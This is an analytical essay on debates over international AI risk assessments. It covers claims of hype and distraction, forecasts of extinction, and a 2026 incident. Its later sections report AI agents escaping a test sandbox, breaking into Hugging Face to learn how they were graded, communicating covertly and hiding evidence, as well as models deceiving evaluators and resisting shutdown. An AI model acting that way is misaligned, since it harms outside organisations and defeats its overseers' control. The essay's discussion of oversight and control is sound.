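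Bengio and colleagues also write that most companies say little about their training data, which can hide the use of copyrighted work, and that they have more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. They add that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and that the victims of a fake sexual image suffer harm that the developer doesn't.

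Some passages read like promotion. The introduction opens with AI systems that pass professional exams in law and medicine and answer PhD-level science questions as well as experts do. Only two pages later does it warn that such tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is. In a foreword, Britain's AI minister hopes the effort will "build trust, enable adoption" and bring prosperity. An official who stopped reading there would have a rosier picture than the chapters give, but the executive summary corrects it by stating that leading systems fail at some simple tasks.

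### Do investors and officials believe the warnings?

Nobody seems to have tested the third and fourth steps of the advertising argument, on which everything else depends. Researchers could do so without much difficulty by showing fund managers a company's warning about its own model, telling half of them that an international panel had cited it, and asking all of them what they would pay for the company's shares.

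The 2025 philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* considers the broader claim that talk of existential risk causes hype and investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI and the rush to build more of it made other people worry. The order of events supports this. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the well-known statement on extinction followed six months later, and the first international assessment appeared a year after that. The assessments therefore can't have started the boom. They might still add to it, but investors deciding whether to fund a data centre can look at sales figures and test results, so they probably don't need a UN report as evidence that AI is powerful.

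The paper also argues that even if warnings did cause hype, the hype would be unlikely to distract from present harms. Companies worry about immediate scandals because these damage their brands. The paper cites agreements at OpenAI that it interprets as restricting discussion of all kinds of harm. A company that wanted to use extinction as a distraction would have encouraged people to talk about it.

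### Does fear of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

The crowding-out charge became prominent in 2023. In a June editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes, the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The idea is plausible, since people can pay attention to only so many things and extinction is more dramatic than a biased hiring program. But alarm about one risk can also increase concern about others, so someone who reads that AI might escape human control may become more suspicious of the hiring program too.

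Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the first direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, held in February, May and June 2024. All participants were American except 1,500 Britons in May. They read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

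People then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms and benefits, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction theory is right, those who had read about existential risk should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group. The table shows the difference between the two groups, with the adjusted *P* value in brackets. This is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

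| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven figures points towards distraction. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In June, with a larger sample, the difference was slightly positive. A rough calculation from the published June figures gives a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely. The two results may differ partly because of the British participants, or because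 people rated one randomly chosen harm of each kind in May but all of them in June.

The only clear effect on people's views of immediate harms came in February, when reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable, not less, of causing such harms. In June, people in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, but participants read only five headlines. These raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and years of such coverage might have a larger effect. The participants also read news, and an official assessment might carry more authority.

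Most importantly, people rating risks don't have to choose between them, as a minister with money for only one new team would. They can give both extinction and fraud nine out of ten. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks, which comes closer to a real choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Hoes is suitably careful in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

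No one appears to have repeated the test since. In a related study, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried several themes on 1,063 people to see which messages about AI make people want to act. Existential risk was the weakest theme, and jobs and children were the strongest. Most of the authors work for groups that campaign or advise on AI policy, and they did not test for distraction. But if extinction moves people less than unemployment does, warnings about it are unlikely to draw much public attention away from job losses.

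### Money, summits and officials' time

Many ethics researchers worry less about the public being distracted than about institutions being distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, accepts that the Zurich experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. No experiments have tested any of this, so the evidence consists of cases, each with several possible causes.

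Any shift away from present harms is easiest to trace in research funding. Coefficient Giving's $400 million for AI safety in 2025 is far more than most ethics groups can hope to receive, but its donors might not have spent that money on biased algorithms even if they had never heard of existential risk. If fear of extinction were drawing money away from AI ethics, one would expect ethics funders to give less as that fear grew, but in 2023 some gave more. That August, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation granted $1.3 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's previous grant to the League was less than half as large and covered five years. In November, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on AI's present effects on rights, workers and democracy. These are a few grants from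 one year, and nobody knows what the foundations would have given otherwise. Effects on university budgets and doctoral students' choices could matter more, but they are untested.

Severe risks dominated the Bletchley summit of 2023, where three of the four discussions of risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered effects on society such as threats to democracy and fairness. The next two big summits had broader agendas, even though a full safety report came out just before each one, which counts against the charge that official warnings captured the agenda. The five themes of the Paris summit in February 2025 were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. In New Delhi a year later, one of seven working groups was about safe and trusted AI, and the others dealt with subjects such as skills,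 inclusion and economic development. In his foreword to the 2026 report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data.

The summits focused less on catastrophic risks even as the assessments grew longer. Their attention shifted partly to present harms, but more to economic growth. At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

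Changes at Britain's AI Safety Institute are better evidence for the critics. Three days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. Its priorities would be weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government thus put severe risks ahead of a present harm that ethics researchers care about, at the same institute that runs the safety report's secretariat. But fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms too, and the new name reflects an interest in national security more than a fear of extinction. The timing suggests that ministers also wanted to please the new American administration, which disliked talk of both safety and bias and removed "safety" from its own institute's name that June.

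American policy suggests that the two kinds of concern can gain and lose government support together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and also dealt with discrimination, privacy, fraud and job losses. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, a setback both for people worried about rogue AI and for those worried about biased AI.

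The trade-off is most visible in experts' time, because a small group can write only so much. The UN Panel wrote its first brief on loss of control and not on the environment, and the safety report dropped bias and privacy. In both cases catastrophic or frontier risks took a place that another subject might have had, which is crowding out, though on the scale of a few dozen authors. Whether it spread further depends on how officials divided their own time afterwards. Researchers could check ministers' diaries, staff numbers and parliamentary questions, but so far nobody seems to have done so.

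## Are the catastrophic risks in the reports still speculative?

The assessments' authors spent time on loss of control that they could have spent on bias or the environment. Whether that was a good use of it depends partly on how real the danger is. Critics such as Kratsios call it "speculative", a word that can mean at least three things:

- Nobody has observed anything of the kind. Human extinction caused by AI fits this description, and always will for as long as anyone is around to check.
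- Researchers have observed it only in tests, under conditions they arranged themselves.
- It has happened outside tests on a small scale, and the speculation is that it could also happen on a catastrophic one.

If a danger has appeared only in tests, the main question is how closely the tests resemble real use, but if it has already happened on a small scale, the question is what would have to change for the damage to become catastrophic. Extrapolating in this way is legitimate. Engineers do it when they find a crack in one bridge and inspect others of the same design without waiting for a collapse.

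### Where the risks stood in late 2026

| Risk | Outside tests | In tests | Still extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | criminals and states use AI in real attacks | models find and exploit software flaws | an attack that cripples a country |
| Biological misuse | no known attack; one company says it blocked worrying research | mixed results on how much AI helps novices | a pandemic started with AI's help |
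| Loss of control | AI agents broke into other organisations' systems | models deceive evaluators and resist shutdown | agents that nobody can stop |
| Human extinction | never | no test is possible | all of it |

Cyberattacks are the least speculative of these risks. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which hackers used Anthropic's AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. A catastrophic attack would be the same kind of event, but with more capable attackers, more vulnerable targets and defenders who failed to keep up. Defenders have the same tools, so it is uncertain whether they will fall behind.

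The evidence on biological misuse comes almost entirely from tests, and their results disagree. Anthropic's trial, which found "substantial assistance" from models without safeguards, used stand-in tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. About 5% of the people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

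Would-be attackers have failed at laboratory work before. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks failed. The laboratory trial is therefore reassuring, though less than it first appears, because only a handful of people in either group finished, which makes a modest effect hard to detect, and because it tested models from mid-2025.

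Veiga reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. That description may cover much legitimate biology, and the company is the only source. The disclosure still suggests that someone other than testers is asking models for help with such research.

Of the risks in the reports, the evidence changed most for loss of control. When the 2025 safety report came out, that evidence consisted of experiments and arguments. By autumn 2026 there had been several real incidents, all small compared with the scenarios that worry people.

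### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

The best sceptical argument comes from two people who have worked on the safety report, Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor as a writer. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and that governments should therefore ignore such estimates. They do not argue that extinction is impossible.

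They consider three ways of defending a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does when estimating a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases. People have tried using the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither is any guide to whether humans will lose control of a superintelligent machine.

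Scientists can sometimes calculate a probability from theory, as they can for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can estimate how much energy it would take to wreck the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less, and a quarter put it very close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in. One scenario was that AI would accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

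A good forecasting record is little evidence that someone can estimate very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this affects only one forecast in 100, and makes her score on that forecast only slightly worse. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common way of grading forecasts, her average score is worse by something like 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Luck shifts the average of *N* forecasts by about √(0.1/*N*), so it takes around 100 million forecasts to distinguish her fault from luck. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes about a trillion.

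They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates small risks. This goes too far, because their figures depend on an odd set-up in which the two forecasters answer different questions, few of them about rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, then by a rough calculation a little over a thousand questions would give the better forecaster a 95% chance of getting the better score. A tournament of that size would be large but possible. It still wouldn't show that someone good at forecasting rare storms and coups is also good at forecasting the end of the world.

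Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect exaggerated risk estimates. One is self-selection, which they think affects forecasters as well as AI researchers. Another is the logarithmic scoring rule, which imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who answers zero and turns out to be wrong, so an unsure forecaster has good reason to err upwards.

They conclude that a government owes people reasons they could reasonably accept when it restricts their freedom, and that a guess is not enough to justify burdensome measures such as limits on publishing open models. They argue that governments should choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible.

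A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus replied, in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can see who has been right about AI progress, and that they can complement scenarios and verbal predictions. This is convincing for AI progress but much less so for extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecasts. A better objection is that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. As a reader pointed out beneath the essay, they make this claim confidently while saying that nobody can estimate the probability.

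Surveys of AI researchers mostly support the sceptics' doubts. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%. Another version of the question asked only about cases where people's inability to control AI caused these outcomes, and the median was 10%. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the figures depend heavily on the wording.

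Between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor object that worried researchers may have been more likely to reply to the survey. The answers are also three years old, and the events of 2026 may have changed many minds. The survey is close to worthless as a measure of the danger, but it is better evidence of what researchers believe, and it suggests that concern about extinction extends well beyond the safety community.

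This argument largely doesn't apply to the international assessments, because they don't rely on such numbers. The 2026 safety report uses its OECD scenarios and expert forecasts mainly to describe how AI might develop by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting progress, because people can check the results and forecasters can earn a reputation. The report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control "unusually ambiguous", a phrase Veiga quotes. One weakness of scenarios is that an official can't tell from them whether acceleration is as likely as a plateau.

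The argument is a problem for people who do quote figures. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%. Huang put the chance by 2030 at zero, and neither has a method that would persuade the other.

### What happened in the summer of 2026?

According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Agents that were supposed to work separately also communicated with one another, partly through an old wiki, and some had attacked a public software repository.

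On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company had gone to the police before it knew whose software was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. The breach was serious but did limited damage. Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

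OpenAI's explanation changed over the following weeks. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the breach mainly as a security issue. It now thinks that the models resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and that a highly capable, unreleased research model was primarily responsible.

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Meta reported a similar incident in early August.

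### How did the UN Panel interpret it?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on 21 September. In the press release, Bengio names three conditions that researchers have long thought could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

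The Panel's "default interpretation" is the fairly mundane one that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards aren't advancing as fast as capabilities. The Panel then raises what it considers a graver concern, that current training methods may give agents goals nobody intended, and that such agents may break safety rules they understand and hide the evidence. Better security would solve the problem under the default interpretation, but it might not be enough if the graver concern is right, because agents that understand a safeguard can plan around it.

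The Panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will be able to control such systems in future. In passages that Tucker and colleagues quote, it reports that some experts find extinction plausible, others find it highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. This is a clear improvement on the July report, which recorded almost no disagreement about loss of control.

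One line in the press release, "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", is much less careful. It is hard to reconcile with the default interpretation, because if OpenAI neglected the traditional safeguards, the incident can't show that they no longer work.

### Was it negligence and nothing more?

Many cybersecurity specialists think the catastrophic risks are still speculative, and they have good evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company saw models escaping their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) in late May and let the evaluation run. This admission is credible because companies seldom volunteer that they could have prevented a disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods of control would have stopped the breach.

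Tucker and colleagues argue that the agents' behaviour came from how they were set up, not from a machine going rogue. They write that when agents have a fixed goal, the legitimate options are removed, and norms are weak or unenforced, "harmful shortcuts become the logical route". On this view, the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do. They ask why the UN Panel chose this incident for its first brief, and why it presented a familiar failure of design and oversight as a new class of risk. They also accuse rival companies of publicising similar failures to make their own models look powerful.

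But under this explanation, a system takes harmful shortcuts because its training and situation favour them, which most researchers would call misalignment. Tucker and his co-authors therefore agree with the Panel on much of the mechanism and disagree mainly about blame. Even that disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the brief has a disclaimer, which Tucker and his co-authors quote, stating that words like "goal" and "cheat" describe behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Salvaggio had asked for a sentence like that in the July report.

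Proof of negligence doesn't rule out the more serious concern. Poor security can explain how the agents got out, but not whether they would also try to escape a secure test. Researchers could find out by running the same agents in a properly secured copy of the test, with clear rules, and counting how often they still try to get out. If the attempts almost stop, carelessness explains most of what happened. If the attempts continue and the agents get better at hiding them, the Panel is right to worry about training.

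OpenAI's revised explanation is weaker evidence than its admission about May, because a company looks less careless when it blames misalignment, a problem for the whole field, than when it blames its own security team.

The critics have a stronger case about language. The Panel writes in the brief that some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group, and compares some of their written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people. Tucker and colleagues reply that such text is only what was plausible given the training data and context, and doesn't reveal an intention. The popular accounts were far worse. Marcus (2026) recounts in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described three consecutive "secret AI civilizations", and that the neuroscientist Anil Seth called his version dangerously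 misleading. Seth nevertheless accepted that the agents did "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies must greatly improve their testing environments.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) makes a philosophical case against the idea of rogue AI. It argues that a truly general intelligence would notice when a plan had become absurd and would question it. Language models can't do this, on its account, because they are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story they are in, so the incidents show the limits of AI's generality. This may well be right about how the models work, but software is dangerous if it can break into a company and can't recognise that this is an absurd way to take a test. Archer and Suhendra accept that such systems pose risks.

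The practical disagreement is about remedies. Tucker and colleagues think that liability for corporate misbehaviour is already enough reason to act, so the Panel did not need to bring in a contested story about catastrophe. The Panel does discuss liability, but warns of difficulties over causation, over what counts as reasonable care, and over losses too large for one firm to cover. A court could make OpenAI pay Hugging Face, but no company could cover the losses from a pandemic or a month without electricity, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent such disasters.

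### Is AI still a normal technology?

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism rests on the view of AI in their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades and people to stay in control of it. They call it "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent, which they say both utopians and pessimists tend to do.

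They also define "speculative" more precisely than most critics. They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether its true probability is zero and further research could tell us. They put catastrophic misalignment in this category and give it low priority. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, rejects both the category and the low priority. It also rejects their claim that people can control AI systems adequately without first aligning them.

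By that definition, the events of summer 2026 settled a small part of the question by showing that the chance of AI agents breaking out of a company's tests and attacking outsiders is above zero. It is still unknown whether the chance of a catastrophe is zero.

In their September 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan list what they got wrong. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, rather than when they sell them. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underrated how uneven AI's abilities are, so they didn't see how fast it could improve in one field, such as hacking. They now consider AI-driven cyberattacks an urgent risk and think AI could plausibly shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

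Their other views haven't changed. They deny that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and want governments to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and build defences against each. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in *control*, meaning methods that limit what an agent can do whatever its goals, and expect this to achieve more than further work on alignment. Unlike people who blame negligence alone, they consider control an unsolved problem, and expect it to keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in it.

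They also claim support for what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' bad behaviour was discovered, and caused an outcry, while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and poor at hiding what they did. If that pattern holds, society will get warnings before a disaster and have time to respond.

The evidence for the hypothesis is limited to incidents that someone noticed. Agents that hid their tracks well would not appear on anybody's list, so the known cases will always make agents look bad at hiding. The hypothesis may still be true, but a warning helps only if the company that receives it stops. OpenAI had its warning in late May and didn't act on it, and the victim announced the attack before OpenAI did.

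### What did the UN Panel's members say in New York?

On the day the brief appeared, members of the Panel spoke at an event in New York, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. People outside the Panel were giving grim warnings. Coxon had said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. An engineer who had left Google DeepMind said it might already be too late.

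An AFP reporter asked about such statements, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Joelle Barral, a Panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, answered that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer has an obvious interest in calm, but her advice is sound. In the same article, Maria Ressa wanted to change a debate that treats the risk as either existential, with killer robots on the way, or unimportant. She said the truth is "far more nuanced" and that people were turning it into ideology.

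Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI's risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence, where experts still disagree. He asked for a rational worldwide discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks. The word "speculative" blurs this distinction. AI agents are known to have attacked Hugging Face. The Panel acknowledges that it is extrapolating when it says more capable agents could do something similar on a scale nobody can stop.

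By then, staff and former staff of AI companies were making the most frightening public claims. The UN Panel's members used their launch that month to ask people to calm down, which is evidence against the charge that the Panel is alarmist.

### Who predicted events better?

| Earlier judgement | What happened | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report, 2024: the risk from current systems is "negligible" | the serious incidents involved much later models | right about the systems it described |
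| Safety report, 2025: abilities that could undermine human control are unlikely for several years, unless progress is extremely rapid | within 18 months, agents escaped a test and attacked outsiders, but people stopped them | not refuted, but too relaxed about smaller failures |
| UN Panel, July 2026: the risk "grows significantly" as agents gain agency | OpenAI disclosed the breach three weeks later | plausible, though still without a source |
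| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025: companies will take basic precautions | OpenAI let an evaluation run after signs of trouble | wrong, as they acknowledge |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: trouble will show before it becomes serious | it did | right so far |

Where the safety report was wrong, it mostly understated the risks, as it did with cyberattacks. A reader of the 2025 edition would not have expected AI agents to break into another company by the summer of 2026. Bengio and colleagues came closer in February 2026, when they warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. But their warning was about tests that miss a danger, whereas at OpenAI the test itself caused the harm.

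The UN Panel deserves less credit for its sentence about a growing risk than the timing suggests. The agents had been misbehaving since May, but the Panel cited nothing to support the claim it made in July. A single incident also can't show how fast a risk is growing.

Sceptics were right that ordinary security would have prevented the breach, and that nothing like a catastrophe followed. But they were wrong to assume that companies will use the safeguards they have. LeCun's confidence that engineers will build in safeguards as they go depends on that assumption, and in this case a leading company didn't use the safeguards it had.

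The evidence only partly supports theories about loss of control. Much of the case for them rests on the idea that agents with almost any goal will try to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. That looks more like the results of faulty training described in the 2025 report, such as a system that learned to write convincing but false summaries, than a bid for power.
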